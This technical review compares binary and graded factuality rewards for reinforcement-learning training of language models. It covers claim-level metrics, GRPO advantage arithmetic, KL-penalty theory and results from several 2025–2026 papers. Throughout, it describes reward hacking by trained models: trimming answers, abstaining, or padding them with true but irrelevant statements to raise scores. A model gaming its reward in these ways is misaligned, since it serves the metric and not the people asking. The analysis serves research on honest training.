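# Binary and graded rewards in factuality training, and whether training for truth costs a model its other skills

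## Factuality rewards and what counts as losing a skill

Factuality training is additional training that aims to make a language model state fewer falsehoods. It targets extrinsic hallucinations, which are statements that the available evidence about the world does not support, as opposed to statements that conflict with the user's prompt. Much recent work uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, an automatic checker gives each one a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

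Researchers disagree about how to compute the factuality reward and about what the training does to the model's other abilities. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Tong Chen et al. (2025) use a binary reward, which is 1 if no retrieved document contradicts anything in the answer and 0 otherwise. They report fewer false statements with little harm to other abilities, and they found that a graded reward, one with many possible values, made the same model's chat answers worse. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Xilun Chen et al. (2025) use a graded reward that combines accuracy, detail and relevance, and they report no loss of helpfulness. Comparing these results requires knowing exactly what each reward measures and which losses each team looked for.

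Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Marie Curie, and the model's answer makes ten claims. Nine are true: she was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1867, she moved to Paris in 1891, she married Pierre Curie in 1895, she helped discover polonium, she helped discover radium, she shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics, she was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize, and she died in 1934. The tenth claim, that she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1921, is false because she won it in 1911.

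This answer's factual precision, the share of its claims that are supported, is 0.9. Its all-or-nothing reward is 0. A judge, a second language model instructed to rate overall quality from 0 to 10, might give it an 8 and might rate a version with the right year about the same. In an example from Tong Chen et al., correcting the factual error in an answer raised their judge's rating by only 0.1.

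If the model drops the false claim, precision and the all-or-nothing reward both rise to 1. They also rise to 1 if it drops eight of the nine true claims along with the false one, so a response with one true claim scores the same as a response with nine.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

The usual way to compute precision for a long answer comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. A language model cuts the text into atomic facts, short sentences that carry one piece of information each. A checker then labels each fact as supported or not by a chosen source, which was Wikipedia in their study of biographies. For an answer y, the score is

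f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in y).

Min and colleagues argued for this measure by showing that all-or-nothing marking can miss large differences in accuracy. In their example, one biography has a precision of 66.7% and another has 10%, but both score zero under the strictest earlier definition of support. Long answers nearly always mix supported and unsupported facts. ChatGPT's biographies in their tests contained about 35 facts each and averaged 58% precision.

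The definition makes simplifications that start to matter once someone trains a model to raise the score. Every fact has equal weight, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score no more than a wrong middle name. The average leaves out answers in which the model abstains (declines to answer). Min and colleagues also warn that the score ignores recall, so a model can improve it by abstaining often or writing fewer facts.

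Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adapted the method to ordinary questions, where advice, opinion and metaphor sit among the facts. Their pipeline extracts only verifiable claims, sends each one to Google as a query, and compares it with up to ten results. It also adds a recall term. With S supported claims out of C extracted claims,

precision P = S / C, recall R = min(S / K, 1), VeriScore = 2PR / (P + R),

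where K is the median number of claims that the tested models' answers contain in that domain. If K is 20, the Curie answer has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 0.45 and a VeriScore of 0.6. A one-sentence answer with a single true claim has perfect precision but a VeriScore of about 0.1.

Recall in this sense is a rough measure of coverage, which is how much of the information the question calls for appears in the answer. The formula only counts true claims, so an irrelevant one counts as much as a relevant one. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) finds this weakness across the claim-level metrics.

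Papers also calculate VeriScore in slightly different ways. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets K to the median number of supported claims and runs the pipeline on GPT-5. Tong Chen et al. run it on a much smaller model, Qwen3-32B, and check claims against stored web pages. When they use it to pick training examples, they take only the percentage of correct claims, without recall. Two papers that report training on VeriScore may therefore have rewarded different things.

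### One training step

A popular algorithm for turning these scores into training is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). A step starts from a prompt. The model samples a group of answers to it, called rollouts: 64 per question in the DeepSeek work, eight in that of Tong Chen et al. A verifier, the model that compares a response with evidence and issues the score, gives each rollout a reward r. GRPO converts the reward of rollout i into an advantage:

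A(i) = (r(i) − group mean of r) / (group standard deviation of r).

Training then raises the probability of every token, or word fragment, in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it in a rollout with a negative one. A cap limits how far a single update can go. The advantage depends on how a rollout compares with the other answers to the same prompt.

Suppose the Curie answer, with a precision of 0.9, is in a group of eight whose precisions are 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.17, so the Curie answer has an advantage of +0.58. Under an all-or-nothing reward, only the two error-free answers earn 1. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the Curie answer has an advantage of −0.58. The precision reward therefore makes the answer more likely, including its false date, while the all-or-nothing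 reward makes it less likely. The sign of the advantage under precision depends on the other answers in the group. If the other seven were error-free, the Curie answer would have a negative advantage under either reward.

If all eight rollouts contain an error, the all-or-nothing rewards are identical, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing about factuality to that step. A precision reward still ranks the eight. If exactly one rollout is clean, its advantage under the all-or-nothing reward is about 2.6. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how, in general, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

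With graded rewards, the same division erases the size of the gaps between scores. A group split evenly between precisions of 0.90 and 0.92 produces exactly the same advantages as one split evenly between 0.2 and 0.9. When the answers are nearly equal, the verifier's error on a single claim can determine which ones training favours.

The other half of the objective is the KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting version. In full, training maximizes

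average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model),

where the KL divergence measures how far the current model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and the coefficient β sets the price. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence as q − log q − 1, with q the starting model's probability for a piece of text divided by the current model's. That expression is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The DeepSeek team set β to 0.04, and Tong Chen et al. used 0.001 for their larger model and 0.003 for their smaller one.

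A high β preserves the model's old behaviour, including its errors, while a low β leaves more room for reward hacking, in which the model raises its reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose, such as answering in one safe sentence. The penalty applies only to answers on the training prompts, so if those are all factual questions, it protects arithmetic and programming only indirectly.

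### What a binary reward can separate

The word "binary" says only that the reward has two values, and the literature uses it for rewards that separate quite different things.

In mathematics, the verifier usually compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the standard rule, which assigns a reward of 1 if the two are equivalent and 0 otherwise. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The rule needs a reference answer, which a biography does not have.

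Tong Chen et al. use a binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), for which a verifier checks the whole response for contradictions with retrieved documents. Under the verifier's instructions, an omission is not an error, and information absent from the documents still earns 1 if nothing in them contradicts it. Their 2025 abstract describes the reward more strictly, as 1 only for output that is "entirely factually correct". The abstract of the 2026 conference version describes it more exactly, as 1 for a response that contains no contradictions with retrieved evidence.

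A stricter rule would give a 1 only when the evidence supports every claim. For a short answer that makes a single claim, the rules apply as follows.

| Answer | Correct or not | Contradicted or not | Fully supported or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the documents confirm it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True, but the documents do not mention it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| False, and the documents contradict it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
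| False, but the documents do not mention it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 1 | Depends on the rule for answers without claims |

The rows where the documents neither support nor contradict a claim describe common cases. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims from model answers with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and left about 42% unsettled, often because a claim was too vague to check or because no result mentioned some part of it. If the outcomes for an answer's ten claims were independent and followed these rates, the answer would have no contradicted claims about three times in four (0.972 to the tenth power is 0.75) and be fully supported about once in 400 (0.55 to the tenth power is 0.0025). Real errors cluster, and better retrieval would settle more claims, so these figures do not predict how either reward behaves in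 training. They do suggest that we can infer little about "fully supported or not" from a result about "contradicted or not".

A cutoff can also make a graded score binary. Tong Chen et al. tried a version that converted VeriScore to 1 or 0 at a threshold of 0.5, which a precision of 0.9 easily exceeds. A ternary reward assigns separate values to a correct answer, an abstention such as "I don't know", and a wrong answer.

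### Four kinds of loss

Capability loss is a drop in a model's performance, after training, on tasks other than the one it was trained for. Papers often report it as a single number called something like "utility", but at least four different things can go wrong, and tests for one can miss another.

The model may forget facts. This is easy to confuse with abstention, because a model that has learned to say "I don't know" gives fewer right answers even if it knows as much as before. To distinguish the two, the evaluator measures forced-answer accuracy by asking the same questions again and requiring a best guess. Tong Chen et al. do this with PopQA, which has short questions about well-known and obscure entities, and with GPQA, which has graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. If forced-answer accuracy holds while the number of right answers falls, the model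 has become more reluctant to answer but has not lost the knowledge.

Factuality training may weaken reasoning or coding. GSM8K tests grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, and HumanEval tests short programming tasks by running the model's code. Both have definite right answers, so a drop in either score is hard to dispute. Tong Chen et al. found that these scores hardly moved under any of the methods they tried, and they suggest the likely reason is that factuality training uses few prompts that resemble either test. Steady GSM8K scores are therefore weak evidence that the model still writes good answers to open questions.

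Chat quality may suffer, with answers becoming less helpful, less complete or worse organised. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare the model's responses to 805 varied instructions with another model's, and reports how often the judge prefers the model's response. Arena-Hard uses the same kind of judge on more difficult user prompts. IFEval is narrower. It uses about 500 prompts to test whether the model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, so a model could pass with dull or empty text of the right length.

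Finally, answers may become less informative or more evasive. The Curie biography could shrink to three safe sentences, or turn into remarks about her importance to science that no document would contradict. Precision cannot detect this, and a chat benchmark may not either. Tong Chen et al. report length-controlled AlpacaEval scores, which correct for judges' preference for long answers, but this correction can also make a real loss of content harder to see. The direct measures are the number of correct claims per answer, coverage, and the share of questions on which the model abstains.

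An average score can hide the loss of a skill. A ten-point drop on one of ten benchmarks lowers the mean by only one point.

### Where the worry comes from

The fear that training a model to behave better makes it less able is older than factuality rewards. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on people's rankings of its answers. Human raters strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, and it was more truthful, but it did worse on several public tests: the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP, the common-sense test HellaSwag, and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax" and removed much of it by mixing in updates on the original pretraining text, which did not reduce the raters' preference for the model.

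Factuality soon became a training target of its own. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled several answers to each prompt, scored their truthfulness automatically, and formed pairs in which the more truthful answer was preferred. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses a fixed set of such pairs and needs no new samples during training. The resulting model's error rate was 58% lower than that of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. Tian and colleagues counted correct and incorrect facts separately, which helps avoid mistaking an answer with fewer facts for a more accurate one. When they ranked the pairs by FActScore, the model produced more correct facts and fewer incorrect ones.

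In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) objected that this work had overlooked instruction following. They also found that ordinary alignment can increase hallucination, because its rewards tend to favour long, detailed answers, and that more truthful training text does not guarantee a more truthful model. In a pilot study on biographies, a small Llama-2 model started with a FActScore of 39.1. Training it to prefer biographies written with the help of retrieved documents over its own lowered the score to 23.5. Training it to prefer the better of its own biographies raised the score to 41.6. They attributed the drop to facts in the retrieved text that the model did not know, arguing that imitating such text teaches a model to assert unfamiliar things. GRPO avoids this problem because it scores only what the model itself writes.

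The full FLAME method first sorts instructions by whether they call for facts, and applies a factuality reward only to those that do. It keeps that reward separate from the one for instruction following, and discards any pair whose answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction. Lin and colleagues report a FActScore 5.6 points above that of standard alignment, and a 51.2% win rate on AlpacaEval against the conventionally aligned model, where 50% means parity. They concluded that the extra truthfulness had not weakened instruction following. However, Amatya and colleagues measured a win rate of 37.7% when they rebuilt the training with substitutes for the unreleased reward models and the retired judge.

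## The case for rewards that pay for content

An all-or-nothing reward penalizes the model for any error and gives no credit for what the answer contains. Several research groups argue that such a reward teaches a model to say less, and that it should therefore also give credit for the information an answer ought to include. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *From Refuse to Richness* that "unsupported content is penalized, but missing content is not."

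An all-or-nothing reward can give a model a strong incentive to say less. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. A 20-claim answer then has a 36% chance of containing no errors, and a five-claim answer has a 77% chance. By leaving out 15 claims, about 14 of them true, the model more than doubles its average reward.

Rewarding factual precision creates a different incentive, which can lead a model to pad its answers as well as trim them. If 95% of an answer's claims are true, dropping claims at random leaves the expected precision at 95%, so brevity alone doesn't raise the reward. Precision rises when the model drops a claim it is unusually unsure of or adds one it is unusually sure of. If 60% of the claims in an answer about an obscure lawyer are true, every safe sentence about what lawyers do raises the score. An extra reward for each true claim strengthens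 the incentive to pad.

### Precision, detail and relevance

Xilun Chen et al., most of them at Meta, ran into both problems. In an early experiment, their model answered the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney, saying that it had few details about his work, and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. A claim-by-claim checker would not mark this answer down, because the facts are correct. Chen et al. also describe an extreme case, in which a model recites the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question and scores high on both accuracy and detail.

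Their reward has three terms:

reward = S / (T + 1) + a × log(1 + S) + b × J,

where S is the number of supported claims, T is the number of all claims, and J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model and 0 otherwise. The weights a and b set the price of detail and of relevance. A response that does not separate its reasoning from its final answer in the required format earns −1.

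Xilun Chen et al. add 1 to the denominator of the precision term to avoid dividing by zero, but this also halves the reward for an answer consisting of one true claim. An answer with nine true claims and no false ones scores 0.9, and one with 50 scores 0.98. The biography of Marie Curie, with nine true claims and one false one, scores 0.82. Removing the false date raises the score to 0.90, and then removing eight of the true claims lowers it to 0.50. Plain precision is 1 for both shortened versions.

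The detail term rewards each additional supported claim, but by less as the answer grows. Its weight, a, determines how much guessing is worthwhile. The untrained model's answers averaged roughly 23 supported claims out of 45. For an answer like that, the precision term alone rewards adding a claim that has more than a 50% chance of being true. Adding the detail term lowers that threshold to about 42% when a is 0.1 (using natural logarithms) and to about 49% when a is 0.01.

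The relevance term guards against answers like the one about Leon Wildes. The judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it was before the team trained it. It writes its own answer to the question, then decides whether that answer or the trained model's is better. With b at 0.1, a win for the trained model adds as much to the reward as ten percentage points of precision.

The team first fine-tuned the model on 3,000 synthetic questions, using the most precise of ten sampled answers to each, and then ran GRPO on 4,000 more. Their version does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so a large reward gap between two answers has more influence than a small one. They had to rebuild the VeriScore pipeline to run in parallel, which cut the checking time from about two minutes per response to under five seconds.

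In the July 2026 version of the paper, average precision on six benchmarks of long factual answers rises from 45.0% to 68.1%, so the hallucination rate falls from 55.0% to 31.9%. Supported claims per answer rise from 23.5 to 29.0. GPT-4o, as judge, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's 54.4% of the time. For comparison, the team also trained the fine-tuned model with DPO on pairs chosen for their difference in precision. That model reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but GPT-4o chose its answers only 37.8% of the time.

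The team also varied the weights, with these average results:

| Terms in the reward | a | b | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
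| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The paper's main model was trained with the detail weight, *a*, set to 0, so its 23% gain in supported claims came from the precision and relevance terms. The model with a small detail weight is a close alternative, and Xilun Chen et al. consider both reasonable choices.

The precision-only reward cut the total number of claims from 45.6 to 40.1 but raised the number of supported ones, so it did not simply make answers thinner. The win rate suffered because some of the added facts had little to do with the question. Rewarding detail as well raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but it lowered the win rate further, to 36.9%, and on inspection the team found more general statements that were true but irrelevant. Adding the relevance judge fixed both problems, though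 precision was 1.6 points lower than with the precision-only reward. With *a* set to 0.1, the irrelevant statements returned despite the judge, and there were more unsupported claims.

The paper's claim of undiminished helpfulness depends on the judge and covers a limited range of tasks. All six benchmarks test long factual answers, much like the training questions, so they cannot detect a loss in arithmetic, programming or ordinary chat. Two benchmarks also raise the average win rate of 54.4% considerably: LongFact (65.2%), which requires several paragraphs on a given topic, and biographies (59.8%). On a set of difficult prompts checked by people, the trained model won 47.1% of the comparisons.

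All the measurements are automatic. VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the final precision scores, although with different underlying models, and GPT-4o replaced the small Llama judge for the final comparison. Xilun Chen et al. acknowledge that training may have fitted the model to VeriScore's quirks, and that they did no human validation, which was earlier estimated to cost about $4 per response.

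One of their examples shows both the gain and a possible weakness. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the untrained model invents a founder and lists the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist on the staff. The trained model drops these details, gives the hospital's address, and says it was founded as an almshouse in 1736. It also adds remarks that are hard to get wrong and tell the reader very little, such as that the emergency department is busy, "indicating its critical role in urgent care", and that the hospital's work during the pandemic shows its continuing relevance.

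### Which graded reward Binary RAR beat

Tong Chen et al. compared Binary RAR with a graded reward based on VeriScore. Binary RAR cut Qwen3-8B's average hallucination rate on long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, while the VeriScore reward cut it to 40.6%. In their October 2025 paper, they cite Xilun Chen et al. as the model for the VeriScore reward, but they describe only the checking pipeline and mention neither a detail term nor a relevance judge. One variant rewards the percentage of claims that the documents do not contradict "instead of supported claims", which implies that the standard version rewarded the percentage of supported claims. If so, Binary RAR beat a precision reward, and the closest match in Xilun Chen et al. is the precision-only run, which also made answers less helpful.

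On this reading, the two papers agree more than their abstracts suggest. Training Qwen3-8B on VeriScore lowered its AlpacaEval score from 54.7 to 42.2, even though Tong Chen et al. stopped the run at 1,000 steps, half the usual length, to limit the harm to other benchmarks. Binary RAR left the score almost unchanged. In the answers from the VeriScore run, they found correct statements that were irrelevant or too general to be useful, the same faults that Xilun Chen et al. had found.

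Tong Chen et al. also tried a judge's 0 to 10 rating as the only reward. This kept the AlpacaEval score at 55.0 but raised the average hallucination rate on long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%. They report no run that combines a judge with VeriScore, as Xilun Chen et al. did to preserve helpfulness. Their experiments are good evidence against rewarding precision alone, but they do not show whether Binary RAR would beat a reward for both precision and relevance.

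### From claim counts to checklists

Before they turned to checklists, Wang and colleagues tried simpler ways to stop a strict reward from shortening answers. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a long answer scored 1 if the reference material supported every claim in it and 0 otherwise. It then lost up to 0.2 if a judge found it thin, so the reward already depended slightly on how much content the answer had.

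Answers still became shorter after training. Qwen3-4B gave fully correct answers to 73% of LongFact questions, up from 38%, but the number of claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 14.7. On FACTS Grounding, which asks for answers based on a supplied document, it halved, from 8.5 to 4.2. The model also dropped true information. Multiplying the number of claims by the share that were correct gives a drop from about 20 to 14 correct claims per answer on LongFact, and from about 7 to 4 on FACTS Grounding. On biographies, correct claims rose slightly, from about 5 to 6, even though the trained model declined to answer roughly 30% of the questions.

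Wang and colleagues tested two other ways of encouraging detail. One rewarded an answer if a judge found it more informative than the original model's. This did not noticeably raise the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred shorter ones. The other rewarded a higher number of claims relative to the original answer. This made answers longer but produced the lowest accuracy of the three remedies on all three long-answer benchmarks.

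They also replaced the all-or-nothing factual score with the share of supported claims. The graded score was slightly better for the accuracy of individual claims but showed little advantage in the share of fully correct answers, and they did not pursue it. In that experiment, switching from a binary to a graded factual score had a smaller effect than rewarding the number of claims.

Rewarding a model for each claim also rewards irrelevant claims, whereas a checklist written for each question limits the reward to the information it lists. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward based on a factual checklist compiled before training, together with a score for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. Wang and colleagues focused their 2026 study on the checklist and compared it directly with the alternatives.

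### Five rewards for the same question

For each training question, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash independently list the key points that a good answer should cover. A third model, GPT-OSS-120B, merges the two lists, removes duplicates and keeps at most 25 points, each marked as required or optional. In a checklist for the Curie biography, both of her Nobel Prizes might be required and her move to Paris optional.

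The coverage score C gives priority to the required points:

C = 0.8 × (required points covered / all required points), if any required point is missing,

C = 0.8 + 0.2 × (optional points covered / all optional points), once the answer covers every required point.

On a checklist with eight required and four optional points, an answer that covers six required points scores 0.6, no matter how many optional ones it includes. An answer that covers all eight required points and two optional ones scores 0.9. If a checklist has no optional points, the maximum score is 0.8.

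Wang and colleagues combine C with a grounding score G, which is 1 if the answer contains no unsupported or contradicted sentence and 0 otherwise. If the question comes with a document, the judge checks sentences against it; otherwise, the judge may rely on world knowledge. G is therefore stricter than Binary RAR, which checks only for contradictions. G also penalizes conflicts with a document in the prompt, which are not extrinsic hallucinations.

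They trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with five rewards, keeping the questions and all other settings the same for each model:

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Grounding only | G |
| Grounding with generic detail and relevance | G + 0.1 × log(1 + F) + 0.1 × J |
| Grounding and checklist | 0.5 × G + 0.5 × C |
| Soft mix | 0.5 × G + 0.4 × C + 0.1 × J |
| Checklist only | C |

F is the number of supported sentences, and J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model. The generic reward adapts the one from Xilun Chen et al., but it replaces graded precision with the all-or-nothing G and sets both weights at 0.1. With those weights, Xilun Chen et al. saw padding return and the win rate fall to 45.7%. The study therefore does not test the version they recommend.

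The five rewards score factuality as binary wherever they include it. The comparison is between rewards that give credit for content and one that does not, so it gives no direct evidence on whether using the share of supported claims would work better than G.

Calling the mix "soft" also needs some care, because an answer with an unsupported sentence can earn at most 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, while a fully grounded answer earns at least 0.5. A fully grounded but nearly empty answer therefore never scores below a detailed one with a single unsupported sentence. The mix differs from grounding alone in how it ranks answers within each of these two categories. Among fully grounded answers, it favours the more complete. When every rollout contains an unsupported sentence, the mix still rewards coverage, whereas grounding alone provides no signal.

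The mix can still lead a model to take more risks, because training maximizes the average reward over many answers. Raising coverage from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 0.16 to the reward, the same as raising the chance of a fully grounded answer by 32 percentage points. A model that rarely writes a long answer without errors can get a higher reward by covering the checklist than by trying to avoid every error.

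### What the rewards did to the two models

In early runs with DeepSeek, the strict grounding reward sharply reduced the length of responses within a few training steps, because short answers are less likely to contain an unsupported sentence. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that gives any answer too short to assess a fixed penalty without consulting the judge. The rule applies to all five rewards, so even the published results for grounding alone come from a model that was penalized for very short answers.

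The main results cover four benchmarks close to the training task (FACTS Grounding, LongFact, and biographies with and without a reference text) and two further from it. CL-bench tests how well a model learns from material in its prompt and scores answers against task-specific checklists. The creative-writing test uses prompts from Arena-Hard and measures how often GPT-4.1 prefers the model's text to a fixed baseline's.

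| Model and reward | Grounding | Coverage | Claims per answer | CL-bench | Creative-writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B**, untrained | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Generic detail and relevance | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| Grounding and checklist | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| Soft mix | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
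| Checklist only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B**, untrained | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
| Grounding only | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Generic detail and relevance | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| Grounding and checklist | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| Soft mix | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 | 0.095 | 0.058 |
| Checklist only | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 | 0.092 | 0.056 |

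Rewarding grounding alone nearly doubled the share of Qwen answers with no unsupported sentence, from 0.214 to 0.412. But coverage fell from 0.459 to 0.334, the CL-bench score fell from 0.126 to 0.090, and the creative-writing win rate roughly halved. DeepSeek gained more on grounding and lost more on the other measures, including almost three-quarters of its CL-bench score. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a model is easier to push into refusal-like answers if it learned its long-form style by imitating a larger reasoning model, but they did not test this.

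Rewarding the checklist alone produced the opposite failure. Both models covered more of the required information than with any other reward, and their answers contained about twice as many claims as before. The share of fully grounded answers fell to 0.097 for Qwen and 0.149 for DeepSeek. A checklist specifies what an answer should mention, so without G the reward did little to encourage accuracy in the rest of the answer.

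The soft mix was the only reward that improved both models on grounding, coverage, CL-bench and creative writing. However, it improved grounding much less than the strict reward did. Qwen kept about 30% of the gain from the grounding reward alone, and DeepSeek kept a little under 60%. On DeepSeek, the plain combination of grounding and checklist kept nearly all of that gain and almost as much coverage as the soft mix, but the trained model's creative-writing win rate fell below the untrained model's.

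Wang and colleagues also state that multiplying coverage by grounding, so that one unsupported sentence cancels all credit for content, performs as badly on distant tasks as rewarding grounding alone. Their published results support adding the checklist score to the grounding score, but include no results for multiplication.

Of the two distant tests, CL-bench is closer to the training, because it is scored with checklists and a model trained to satisfy checklists has practised something close to it. Qwen's improvement on it under the soft mix is also small, from 0.126 to 0.136, and Wang and colleagues give no error margins. Creative writing is further from the training task, but the win rate there tends to rise with the number of claims per answer on the factual benchmarks. Wang and colleagues told the judge for their relevance term not to decide on length alone, but they describe no length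 correction for the creative-writing scores, so some of the difference could come from a bias toward longer texts.

Gemini 3 Flash helps to write the checklists and GPT-OSS-120B merges them, and the same two models judge coverage in the final evaluation. In a pilot on 75 questions, the combined checklists covered the content of answers from a wider set of models, which makes serious omissions less likely. The pilot does not show that human readers would agree about what an answer must include.

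### Discrepancies in the figures

For DeepSeek, the figures in the paper's text and results table don't match. According to the text, the generic reward cut the creative-writing win rate from 0.031 to 0.008, but the table shows a proportionally smaller fall, from 0.046 to 0.024. The text also gives the generic reward a CL-bench score of 0.017, which the table lists for grounding alone.

The appendix, which breaks down the factual results by benchmark and judge, makes them even harder to interpret because its figures for DeepSeek disagree with the main table. In the appendix, the grounding-only reward averages 0.496 on grounding and 0.223 on coverage, and the generic reward averages 0.512 and 0.163. The main table has these pairs the other way round, so one of the two must have the labels switched. The soft mix also differs, averaging 0.451 on grounding and 0.436 on coverage in the appendix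 but 0.382 and 0.461 in the main table. It has an advantage over the untrained model in both versions.

A smaller problem is that the published coverage figures don't fit the definition Wang and colleagues give. They say that an answer with an unsupported sentence gets no credit in the main coverage figure. Under that rule, average coverage could not exceed the share of fully grounded answers, yet the checklist-only Qwen model has a coverage of 0.546 and a grounding score of 0.097. The coverage figures must include the content of answers that also contain unsupported sentences.

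The closed-book biographies, which the model writes from memory, matter more for the conclusions. The untrained Qwen model's coverage averages 0.39 across the two judges. Training lowers it to below 0.05 under every reward, including the checklist-only reward, which increased coverage on the other three benchmarks. The checklist-only model makes nearly twice as many claims in these biographies as the untrained one, so brevity cannot explain the drop. The untrained DeepSeek model's coverage is only 0.05, about the same as that of its trained versions.

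The untrained Qwen score is therefore the outlier. Wang and colleagues may have run or scored that model under different conditions, for example with access to the reference text. Alternatively, all five kinds of training may have damaged the model's recall of biographical facts. Wang and colleagues do not discuss the fall in coverage. They treat the test as separate from their main comparison because the trained models' grounding scores on it are near zero, but still include it in the averages.

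This benchmark accounts for about 70% of Qwen's loss of coverage under the grounding-only reward. Across the other three, coverage falls from 0.48 to 0.43, and all of that loss comes from FACTS Grounding, where the number of claims per answer halves. Coverage rises by about 0.01 on both LongFact and biographies with a reference text. On the biographies, the two judges' scores move in opposite directions, falling from 0.82 to 0.68 with Gemini and rising from 0.36 to 0.53 with GPT-OSS.

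Leaving out the closed-book biographies also strengthens the case for the generic reward. Its average coverage on Qwen becomes 0.55, above the untrained model's 0.48, whereas its published average is below the untrained model's. Wang and colleagues argue that generic rewards for detail and relevance do not lead a model to supply the information a question requires. The Qwen results are weak evidence for that, although the soft mix still has higher coverage, at 0.65.

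The DeepSeek results support their view more firmly. Excluding the closed-book biographies, the model's coverage falls from 0.47 to 0.29 under one of the two rewards with disputed labels and to 0.21 under the other, and it falls on each of the three remaining benchmarks. The soft mix raises coverage to 0.56, according to the appendix.

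## What each reward preserves in theory

Researchers who reward detail or coverage want to change what a model includes in its answers, while Tong Chen et al. want a reward that removes errors and changes nothing else. They claim in the abstract of their 2026 conference paper that, in theory, Binary RAR makes answers with errors less likely while "preserving the distribution of error-free responses". This follows from a well-known formula for the best model under a KL penalty. By the same formula, a precision reward can also preserve the distribution of error-free responses, and a model that preserves it can still give much shorter answers.

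### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let a(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, let r(y) be the reward for that answer, and let q(y) be its probability after training. Training maximizes

sum of q(y) × r(y) − β × sum of q(y) × log(q(y) / a(y)),

where both sums run over all possible answers. The first is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model. Now multiply each starting probability by exp(r(y)/β), and divide by the total Z so that the results add up to 1:

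p(y) = a(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β × log(p(y)/a(y)) + β × log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective turns it into

β × log Z − β × KL(q ‖ p).

Training cannot change the first term. The KL divergence in the second is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so p is the single best model. This reweighting, known as exponential tilting, multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward.

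Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out what this means for a reward of 1 or 0. Every answer that passes the check gains the same factor, exp(1/β)/Z, and every answer that fails gets the factor 1/Z. If the starting model is twice as likely to write one passing answer as another, the optimal model is too. Ratios among failing answers also stay fixed, and only the balance between the two groups shifts. If the starting model passes at rate A, the optimal model passes at rate

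A × exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A × exp(1/β)).

The same β therefore has different effects on different models. Dymetman calculates that β must be about 0.23 to bring the pass rate to 90% for a model that starts at 10%, and about 0.45 for one that starts at 50%.

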